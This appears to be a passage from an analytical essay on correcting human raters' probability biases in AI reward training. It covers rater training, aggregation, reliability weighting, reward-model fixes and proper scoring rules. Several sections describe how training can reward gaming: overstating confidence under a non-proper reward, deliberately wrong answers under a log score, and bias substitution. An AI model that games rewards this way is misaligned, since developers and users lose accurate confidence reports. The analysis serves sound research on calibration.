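| 1. The rater gives a probability before seeing any AI answer | Untested as a way to improve grades | Experiments on AI advice recorded first answers, but only to measure how far people moved |
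| 2. The rater sees the base rate as a count of similar cases | Tested on people's own estimates, not on grades | Counts reduce base-rate neglect but don't remove it |
| 3. The rater reads the evidence and gives a posterior | Untested as a way to improve grades | Laboratory studies use this question to measure errors |
| 4. The rater chooses the forecast nearer the posterior | Untested for forecasts | Training in a stated preference model changed choices in tasks with several actions |
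| 5. The rater receives scores once questions resolve | Not tested separately | Tournament forecasters saw their Brier scores whether or not they took a course |

The protocol could improve a grade without eliminating the bias. In the bill example, a rater with d = 0.5 estimated 57% and chose the 60% forecast over the correct 31%. The midpoint between the forecasts is 45.5%. If seeing the counts raised d above about 0.71, the rater's estimate would fall below that midpoint, and the rater would choose the correct forecast while still neglecting the base rate somewhat.

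Step 4 is risky because it ties the grade to a posterior that may be wrong. In the merger example, the rater gave five good reasons too little weight, stopped at 79%, and so preferred a 75% forecast to a better one of 95%. A rule that ties the grade to the posterior would make that rater choose wrongly every time. Raters should therefore be able to revise the posterior after reading the AI's reasoning, and both figures should be recorded. The developer could then check whether the revisions moved raters closer to the actual outcomes or only closer to the more confident answer.

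Scored feedback works slowly because chance can hide a rater's errors over many questions. Suppose a rater says 70% whenever the true chance is 80%. On the 0-to-1 scale, the rater's Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by 0.05 when the event happens and better by 0.15 when it doesn't. The average loss is only 0.01, which would take about 250 independent questions to reach twice its standard error. An error of 20 points would take about 64 questions. Tournament forecasters answered an average of 48 questions in the first year and 65 in the second. Players in the trivia game with Marvin learned from feedback much faster, but each of his answers was either right or wrong.

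Feedback on single questions can also mislead. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, and the trained teams scored worse than untrained people working alone. One unlucky question did not justify abandoning the training. Raters would learn more from immediate scores on questions with known answers, and from large batches of resolved forecasts a few times a year.

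### Teaching a method or an opinion

Trainers write the course, choose the base rate and pick the forecasts that raters see, so training could teach raters the trainers' own opinions. The tournament partly answers this worry, because people who took the course made better predictions about events that hadn't happened yet. They probably wouldn't have if they had learned only the trainers' opinions.

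The answer is weaker for step 2. One in ten similar bills may pass, but perhaps four in ten do if "similar" means bills with the government's support. With that base rate, the committee vote raises the probability to 73% and the 60% forecast wins the comparison, so the choice of reference class determines the grade. A developer could show raters two or three classes, record which one each rater used, and eventually use the outcomes to learn which worked best.

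Showing raters the model's past forecasts also makes it possible to manipulate their judgement. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation by whether the examples represent the model's real behaviour. Showing only the model's best forecasts, rather than a random sample, would therefore count as manipulation.

The objection to training raters is strongest for claims that never resolve, such as "probably, but the evidence is thin". No outcome will show whether the training improved those grades, and if the trainer is wrong, every rater learns the same mistake. But untrained raters also share errors, since they neglect base rates in much the same way. For such claims I would limit the course to problems with a provable answer and keep a random group of raters untrained. If the two groups disagree mainly on claims that no calculation can settle, the course has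 probably taught an opinion.

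## Combining the judgments of many raters

A developer who can't train an error out of each rater can ask more raters and combine their answers. This works well for errors that differ from person to person. Suppose the correct probability of a rate cut is 90%, but raters put it at 83% on average, with individual answers typically about 10 points from that average. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so the average of 100 independent raters will typically be within one point of 83%, but the seven-point gap between 83% and the correct probability will remain. The typical total error falls from 12.2 points for one rater to 7.1 for 100, and another 900 raters would lower it only to 7.0.

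Majority voting can make errors more likely. For example, the same raters might choose between forecasts of 90% and 78%, each picking the one nearer to their own estimate. If their estimates follow a bell curve, about 54% of them will choose 78%, the worse forecast. A single rater is then wrong about 54% of the time, but a majority vote is wrong about 79% of the time with 101 raters and more than 99% with 1,001.

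As mentioned earlier, raters with correlated errors are worth fewer independent ones. If ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors, n raters are worth this many:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges that chose the better of two answers. This made the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, 100 judges would be worth 4.6, and adding more could never raise the total above 4.8. Three of the strongest models, from different companies, were 91% to 93% accurate on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Human raters may share fewer errors than AI models do, but the same calculation applies to both.

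### The pull towards 50%

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, analysed four years of forecasts from the tournament that tested the probability course. They separated the effects of bias, random noise and lack of information. Averaging the forecasts of untrained people working alone improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and discarding information. Crowds ranged from 5 to 75 people, and the average was still biased towards 50% in the larger ones.

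Part of that bias comes from averaging percentages. Suppose the correct odds are 9 to 1, and one rater overstates them by a factor of 4.5 while another understates them by the same factor. Their answers are 98% and 67%, which average 82%. Averaging their log odds instead gives the correct 90%, because the two errors cancel. Averaging percentages can therefore produce a pooled 83% even when raters share no error, so a developer should average the log odds before looking for a shared error. Satopää and colleagues used a similar scale and found that it removed almost all of the bias that averaging had added. It did not remove the bias in the individual forecasts, which were also too close to 50%.

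### Extremising

Extremising means moving a pooled probability further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log odds by a factor above 1. With a factor of 1.5, a pooled 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (odds of 8 to 1).

An example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows when a pooled forecast should be more extreme than the individual forecasts. Two experts are forecasting whether a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin is biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely. An expert who has seen it land heads once should say 67%. If both experts saw the same flip, 67% is also the right pooled answer. If they saw different flips and both were heads, the right answer is 75%, which neither expert could have reached alone. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) similarly argues that forecasters in general sensibly allow for what they don't know,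 but that a group knows more than any of its members.

The tournament evidence fits this explanation. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that extremising generally improves average forecasts, but that teams of superforecasters often need little or none because their members have already shared what they know. Satopää and colleagues also tested an aggregator that typically extremises, and it improved accuracy more than any of the simple averages did. About half of its gain came from reducing noise. On questions still far from resolution, more of the remaining gain came from reducing bias than from combining information.

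Raters who grade the same AI answer usually read the same evidence, like the experts who saw the same flip. The main reason to extremise their pooled estimate is therefore to correct for their bias, and that reason is only as strong as the developer's knowledge of the bias.

Extremising should push the pooled estimate away from the prior, which isn't always 50%, as *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) notes. Suppose 10% of similar bills pass, and raters who have different evidence in a bill's favour give a pooled estimate of 30%. Extremising away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 lowers the estimate to 22%, even though the evidence is favourable, while extremising away from the 10% base rate raises it to 46%.

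### Running the perceived-strength formula backwards

If raters overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence, as the card players did, no single factor can correct them. The perceived-strength formula can be solved for the true strength:

strength = (perceived strength / k)^(1/β)

The following correction is derived from the card experiment, and nobody appears to have tested it on raters. It uses the card players' values, k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, and assumes an even prior. A pooled estimate of 83% has log odds of 1.59. Dividing by 0.88 and raising the result to the power 1/0.76 gives log odds of 2.17, or 90%. The last column shows the results if the developer instead applies the factor that corrects 83% to every estimate.

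| Pooled estimate | Corrected estimate | Factor needed | Result with a fixed factor of 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.5% | 55% | 0.77 | 59% |
| 64% | 64% | 0.99 | 69% |
| 72% | 75% | 1.16 | 78% |
| 83% | 90% | 1.37 | 90% |
| 88% | 95% | 1.47 | 94% |

In the first row, the fixed factor moves the estimate from 1.5 points too high to 4 points too high. When the evidence is weak, the factor should be below 1, which Lichtendahl (2017) calls anti-extremising.

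The correction is very sensitive to k and β. With the basketball fans' values, a pooled 56.5% becomes 59% instead of 55%, and a pooled 83% becomes almost 100%. The correction also depends on how raters took in the evidence. In the earlier example of ten weak reports, a rater who revised after each one reached 78% when the correct answer was 69%. The formula would treat that 78% as a response to one strong report and raise it to 83%.

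Augenblick and colleagues also point out that people may all notice certain features of a piece of evidence and overlook certain others. Their theory would then hold on average across many pieces of equally strong evidence, but everyone may overrate one poll and underrate another. A correction could therefore be right on average and still make particular grades worse. Before applying one to real grades, I would estimate k and β for the raters concerned, using questions with known answers.

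### Weighting raters by reliability

A developer can give better raters more weight instead of adjusting the pooled answer. If raters err independently, a rater who is right 90% of the time should get a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time should get 0.41, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters.

It is hard to tell which raters are reliable when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where observers may disagree about a patient's true response. In the usual procedure, the developer first treats the majority's answers as correct, estimates each rater's error rates against them, and then uses those error rates to recalculate the probable answers. The developer repeats the last two steps until the results stabilize.

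Combining judgments works well when raters make different mistakes. In simulations in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method recovered 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more correct labels than majority vote when no rater was worse than chance. The gap grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when a few raters were usually wrong and the rest missed one of the two types of item more often.

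When raters share a mistake, a method that estimates each rater's accuracy from agreement with the others can give more weight to the less accurate raters. Suppose ten raters compare pairs of forecasts, shown in random order. On half the questions, all ten choose the better forecast. On the other half, the base rate is low, and the same seven raters neglect it and choose the worse forecast, while the other three choose correctly. The method estimates that the seven are always right and that the three are right half the time, the same as chance, so it gives the three no weight.

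More questions make this worse, because Dawid and Skene's model assumes that raters err independently. If the three raters are guessing, the chance of their particular votes on a question is (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. If the seven are guessing, it is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. Each question therefore makes the false explanation 16 times more likely relative to the true one. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) explicitly assumes, for a similar model, that raters are mostly right, because otherwise the true answers and their opposites would fit the votes equally well.

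Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found little benefit from weighting judges by reliability when they shared errors. Nine AI models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and Dawid and Skene's weighting method 70.7%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so an error shared by those people would have been counted as correct.

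Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that raters share and to choose the voting method. For forecasts, these examples could be questions with provable answers. In the ten-rater example, a few problems with low base rates would show that the three outvoted raters were the reliable ones.

### Surprisingly popular answers

A minority may also be identifiable because its members expect to be outvoted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer it. Their method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

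For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is a large and famous city in the state. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if it were the capital, and 60% say yes when it isn't. People who know both figures, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict something in between, perhaps 75%. Only 60% say yes, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

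Across 490 questions, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that others' answers would split fairly evenly. The method also helped when art professionals estimated prices. They knew that few works sell for more than $30,000, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once per person. For a $100,000 work, an average professional had a 30% chance of choosing a high enough price range, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. So a vote can give the base rate too much weight even when each rater uses it properly.

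The method can be used without knowing the outcome, so it is attractive for claims such as "probably, but the evidence is thin". But it works only if some raters have better evidence or reason better than the rest, and if raters' predictions of the vote reflect how it would go if each answer were correct. If all the raters misread a jobs report in the same way and expect others to agree, the vote will match their predictions and the method won't reveal the error. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, argue that the method works for only a narrow range of the ways information can be spread among people, and they propose a more robust alternative.

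Forecasts may pose a special problem. In the experiment with factual statements and hints, people expected others to revise their beliefs even less than they did. Raters with the same expectation would predict too many votes for the cautious forecast. The bold forecast could then get more votes than predicted, making it "surprisingly popular" whether or not it was better. This would offset under-reaction in some cases and create overconfidence in others.

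### Removing inconsistent raters

Another approach is to discard raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found many contradictions in two preference datasets. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the AI replied with a routine greeting.

In the second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. According to the paper's summary, this filtering also moved mean ratings by over 13 points. In the detailed analysis, however, 13.19 points is the difference between the mean ratings of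 the more consistent half of raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. Dropping either half would move the overall mean by about half that amount.

In a simulation with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11. These changes show that the choice of raters matters, but they don't show that filtering makes the labels more accurate. The consistency measure also penalises some legitimate variation, since prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

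For forecasts, filtering out inconsistent raters could remove the ones whose errors cancel out. Suppose the correct probability is 90%. Half the raters always answer 83%, and the other half vary between 80% and 100% but average 90%. The average of the whole group is 86.5%. A consistency filter drops the second half, which lowers the average to 83%.

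## Correcting the reward model or scoring against outcomes

A consistency filter discards all of a rater's choices, including the good ones. A developer can instead discount only the choices that look biased, but this requires an accurate model of how raters go wrong. Another option is to score the AI against what happened instead of asking raters, but this works only for questions that events settle.

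### Discounting choices that look biased

A developer can allow for unreliable raters through the rationality parameter, β, which multiplies the difference between two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. When β is 0, the rater is guessing and the choice carries no information. Developers normally use one β for every choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each choice its own. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The choice then gets

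β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a choice's β falls steeply, from 0.95 at a D of 0.3 to 0.05 at a D of 0.5.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases. Each question had one sound answer and one biased answer. The researchers simulated the preferences instead of collecting them from people, usually by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the sound one. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a small language model, and counted how often that model gave the sound answer to 2,900 new questions.

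| Biased labels per sound label | Sound answers, fixed β | Sound answers, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before any of this training. So at three to one, about 25 points of the 66-point difference are improvement over that rate, and the rest is damage that the adjustment prevented. Lowering β for every choice at once did not help, because it only rescales the scores.

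With three biased choices and one sound choice on the same question, the sound answer gets the higher fitted score if the sound choice's β is more than three times the β of the biased choices. A switch this sharp easily meets that condition whenever the judge is right.

The judge picked out the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. Adjusting β raised the share of sound answers by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point on the four where it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which biases the judge got backwards, and they also used labelled data to choose k and θ. A developer would need a similar set of questions with known answers.

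A second experiment used 205 questions on eight biases, including base-rate neglect. The share of sound answers was 54.6% when the judge assessed only whether the chosen answer was biased, but 9.4% when the judge assessed whether the *question* invited bias, which was no better than using a fixed β. The test had only 21 questions, but the reason is convincing. A correct rating on a low-base-rate question is unusually useful, and a developer who discounts every such question loses that data.

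Since β stays between 0 and 1, the method can discount a biased choice but never reverse it. Suppose every rater neglects the base rate in the bill example and prefers the 60% forecast to the correct 31%. A perfect judge would discount all their choices completely, and the reward model would learn nothing about which forecast is better. The judge also has to recognise the neglect, which it can feasibly do if the answer gives the base rate and the strength of the evidence. On the interest-rate question, it would need its own estimate of the probability of a cut. If that estimate is better than the raters', the developer could use it to grade the forecasts directly.

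### How good the model of the rater has to be

Horter and colleagues draw on earlier theory about inferring what people want from what they do. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known goals and known biases, such as short-sightedness or optimism, and calculated what an ideal observer would infer from their behaviour. An observer who treated a biased person's errors as random, as the Bradley–Terry model does, could end up with worse beliefs about the person's goals than one who ignored the behaviour. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed random errors.

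A biased person's behavior can even reveal more about their goals than a rational person's. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of goals, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, which gave the observer about half of the information needed to identify the goals. Random slips can also be informative if raters make more of them when two forecasts are close.

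These benefits depend on having the right model of rater error, and researchers disagree even about which type of error people make when they revise beliefs. A developer who assumes that raters under-react to new evidence will correct for this by making their judgments more extreme. If the raters had instead neglected the base rate, the correction could move those judgments further from the truth.

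Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a tiny error in the assumed model of human behavior can lead to a very large error in the inferred goals. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose real goals are very far from the inferred ones. This person departs from the model at precisely the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. The construction also requires continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, so it doesn't directly cover a choice between two answers.

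The positive result assumes, roughly, that someone who already prefers an option doesn't switch away from it as it becomes more rewarding. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the real and assumed behaviour. Suppose a model predicts that raters will choose a hedged answer 50% of the time. If they actually choose it 45% of the time, the divergence is 0.005, and if they choose it 40% of the time, it is 0.020. Doubling the gap quadruples the limit on the squared error, so it doubles the limit on the error itself. Even a small improvement in the model of raters therefore tightens the guarantee a little.

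The guarantee covers the reward but not the model trained on it. As the hedging example showed, training on a reward gap of 0.20 can nearly eliminate hedges.

### Why choices alone cannot reveal the bias

Without outside assumptions, raters' biases cannot be learned from the same choices that reveal their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide behaviour into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

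Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of ambiguity, favours absurd answers here. One very simple account is that people want to act exactly as they do and plan perfectly. Another is that they want the opposite and always choose the worst way to get it. Even if the developer finds the sensible account, reversing both the reward and the planner gives an account with opposite goals and about the same complexity.

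A rater who chooses a 90% forecast over a 60% one might believe that the chance of a cut is 80% and want accuracy, or believe that it is 65% and prefer confident forecasts. The theorem allows for stranger possibilities, such as a rater who believes 65% and is trying to pick the worse forecast. Collecting more choices doesn't rule out any of these explanations, because even an observer who can predict every choice perfectly can't tell which one is true.

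Recorded probabilities would help in the realistic cases by separating graders' beliefs from their taste for extreme forecasts. A developer could then fit that taste, γ in the model described earlier, and leave the term out of the reward used for training.

The developer could also correct the recorded probability. Suppose a rater starts at 50%, reads the jobs report, records 67% and chooses the 60% forecast over the 90% one. If the developer estimates from test questions with known answers that this rater's c is 0.5, the recorded odds of 2 to 1 imply evidence worth 4 to 1. The corrected probability is then 80%, which is closer to 90% than to 60%. The developer would therefore reverse the label, which muting cannot do. But if c is really above about 0.63, reversing the label is a mistake, because the corrected probability is below 75% and so closer to 60%.

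This proposal follows from the theory but has not been tested, and it only partly avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Writing down a number is also behaviour, so the developer still has to assume that raters report what they believe. Paying raters under a proper scoring rule gives them a reason to be honest, provided they care about the money. The assumption of honest reporting is still easier to accept than the usual one, that raters choose the better answer apart from random errors.

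### Reward models that favour stated confidence

A developer can also correct the reward model directly, without modelling individual raters. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found an easily measured error. They took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and gave each answer a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), so the scores carried no information about quality.

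The table shows how often one reward model made each choice, before and after Leng and colleagues retrained it.

| Choice made by the reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer over worse answer, no scores attached | 83% | 82% |
| Better answer with low confidence over worse answer with high confidence | 48% | 69% |
| High confidence over low, same good answer | 97% | 64% |
| High confidence over low, same bad answer | 94% | 38% |

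Before retraining, attaching a high confidence score to the worse answer reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance. The retraining used four versions of each pair, with high and low confidence attached to both answers. It taught the reward model to favour high confidence on the answer that raters chose and low confidence on the one they rejected. This worked better on bad answers than on good ones. On good answers, the preference for high confidence should have stayed strong but fell to 64%.

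Raters may not be responsible for this bias. Ordinary preference data seldom contains numerical confidence scores, so the reward models must have learned it indirectly, perhaps from confident wording.

Leng and colleagues' other fix leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. If r is the reward for an answer with the confidence score removed and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

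r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (s − 0.5)

High confidence now raises the reward for answers that score above the recent average and lowers it for the rest. But the formula is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose good answers score 1 above the average and bad ones 1 below, and a model has a 60% chance of giving a good one. Stating 60% adds 0.04 to its expected reward, while stating 100% adds 0.20. The model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% for any answer with an expected score above the average.

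Both fixes usually improved calibration. Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. On school mathematics problems, a model trained in the ordinary way had an error of 0.26. Retraining the reward model reduced it to 0.19, and adjusting the reward reduced it to 0.15, with slightly higher accuracy in both cases. On professional knowledge questions, retraining the reward model left the error at 0.43.

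An outside test on trivia questions was less favourable. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of 0.33 with the retrained reward model and 0.36 with the adjusted reward, against 0.35 for an untuned model. The model tuned with the retrained reward model also answered fewer questions correctly than the untuned one (57% against 63%), so the two may have differed in other ways. Even so, these fixes look unreliable outside the settings Leng and colleagues designed them for.

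### When correcting one bias feeds another

After a bias is removed from the reward, training still pushes the model towards other features that the reward model scores highly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this with length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Reward models tend to give long answers higher scores, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained a small language model at three penalty levels, with four runs at each.

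| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. The model's stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

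Under the strongest length penalty, dropping a ten-token hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" raises the reward by about 0.8, on top of whatever the reward model already gives for sounding sure. The researchers did not show that this was the mechanism, but they expect length penalties to discourage hedging in general.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a real correction from a substitution, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Success depends on how the trained model's own answers change, and the same corrected reward can succeed with one starting model and fail with another. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough to establish success. Twelve showed that the trained model improved but included no check on whether other biases had grown.

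In the experiment, correcting for length shifted the pressure to confidence, and correcting for confidence could shift it elsewhere. If a developer penalises unjustified certainty, a model might write longer answers, agree more with the user, or avoid giving a probability. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested already rewarded vague answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend briefly training at least two starting models on the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers. For forecasts, it would also make sense to measure the share of answers that state no probability.

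### Training with a proper scoring rule

When the right answer is available, a developer can base the reward on it instead of on raters' judgments, which keeps the raters' biases out. The simplest version gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This improves accuracy, but it rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and gives a wrong answer the same score however confident the model was.

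Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q as well, and subtract the Brier score:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

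Other proper scoring rules can reward deliberately wrong answers. The logarithmic score adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If a right answer otherwise earns 1 and a wrong one 0, an honest answer with 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Answering wrongly on purpose gives a higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues avoid this by requiring a bounded score, such as the Brier score.

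Researchers trained a small model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
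|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63% | 0.07 | 54% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On other sets the error was still large, at 0.21, although ordinary training made calibration worse there than no training. The third row is a useful check on the method, because a second model trained only to predict whether the first one was right achieved most of the same improvement. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparisons of this kind with equal data, models and computing budgets, since a developer might get similar results by adjusting a finished model's probabilities.

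Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the logarithmic score but have a different way to keep training from encouraging wrong answers. Their model gives its answer first, and training then treats that answer as fixed and changes only the stated confidence. They report much better calibration, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. The training does not improve the answers themselves.

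### Forecasts of real events

A yes-or-no forecast is simpler to score because the probability is the whole answer, so a developer can use the Brier score alone. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on 100,000 past questions, 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic. Each came with news articles from before the prediction date. The best system, which combined seven training runs, had an average Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions and beat much larger models. It also made $52 in simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket, a return of 10%.

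That system read articles that someone else had selected. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a later 120-billion-parameter model that also read articles selected for it and was trained with the Brier score on about 10,000 past questions. Training could improve how either system weighed evidence but not how it looked for it.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web during training, with filters to block anything published after each question's cutoff date. They trained it on just over 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions with a Brier-score reward. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions, the model scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference too small to show that it forecasts better. The more solid result is that it matched a far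 larger model at about 5% of the cost, although Opus 4.5 was no longer among the strongest models by then.

None of these systems needed anyone to judge whether 70% was a sensible figure. A model trained this way can still pick up people's errors from the text it reads, but the reward no longer reinforces those errors.

### Slow answers and noisy ones

A question about next month's interest rate takes a month to produce one outcome, and a question about 2035 is useless for training now. Developers mostly get around the wait by using questions that have already resolved, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that a model may have seen the answers in its earlier training data. Such a model can state 100%, get a perfect score and learn to express certainty, the opposite of what the training is meant to teach. *FutureWorld* avoids this problem by training on open questions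 and giving the reward once they resolve, so the developer has to wait for the outcomes.

Single outcomes are also noisy. Suppose the correct probability is 70% and a model produces two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The 90% forecast scores better by 0.08 when the event happens, which is seven times in ten, and worse by 0.32 when it doesn't. The 70% forecast is therefore better by 0.04 on average, even though the overconfident one usually scores better on a single question. As with scored feedback for raters, the difference only shows over many questions. Thousands of training questions are enough to reveal a general habit of overconfidence, but only a handful of them may be about central banks or merger law.

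The training method can make this worse. GRPO, which both Damani and colleagues and Afifi and colleagues use in some form, compares several answers to the same question. The original version divides their rewards by the spread within that group. If the group contains only the two forecasts above, this division makes a win by 0.08 count as much as a loss by 0.32. The 90% forecast wins seven times in ten, so training pushes the model towards it. This is the same failure as recording only which forecast won, and it can occur even though the reward is a proper scoring rule. A developer can avoid it by leaving out the division.

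Noise in outcomes also affects the model's reasoning, because reinforcement after a lucky forecast strengthens whatever argument led to it. According to the review, training on single outcomes can produce reasoning that only rationalises the result. Outcome bias in human raters is much the same mistake. Given enough questions, the scoring rule corrects for luck in the probability, but it doesn't grade the explanation separately.

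### Claims that never resolve

A claim such as "the reform probably helped, but the evidence is thin" can't be scored against outcomes if nobody will ever establish whether the reform helped. The same is true of much advice, and of questions where experts disagree about what would count as an answer. One hope is that a model trained to state honest confidence on checkable questions will also do so on uncheckable ones. Damani and colleagues found some transfer between subjects, but every question set they tested had an answer key, because calibration can't be measured without one.

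Raters therefore still have to grade these claims, but a developer can use resolved forecasts to test a correction for their errors. The developer could estimate c, d and γ from half of the resolved questions. On the other half, the corrected labels should identify the forecast with the better average Brier score more often than the original labels do. If they don't, the model of the rater is wrong and the developer has no reason to apply it elsewhere.

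The correction could pass the test and still fail on claims without outcomes, because raters may err differently on those claims. Many of them are political, and Agranov and Detkova's participants expected different revisions on political statements. Values of c and d estimated from interest rates and mergers could therefore be wrong for the answers that need correcting.
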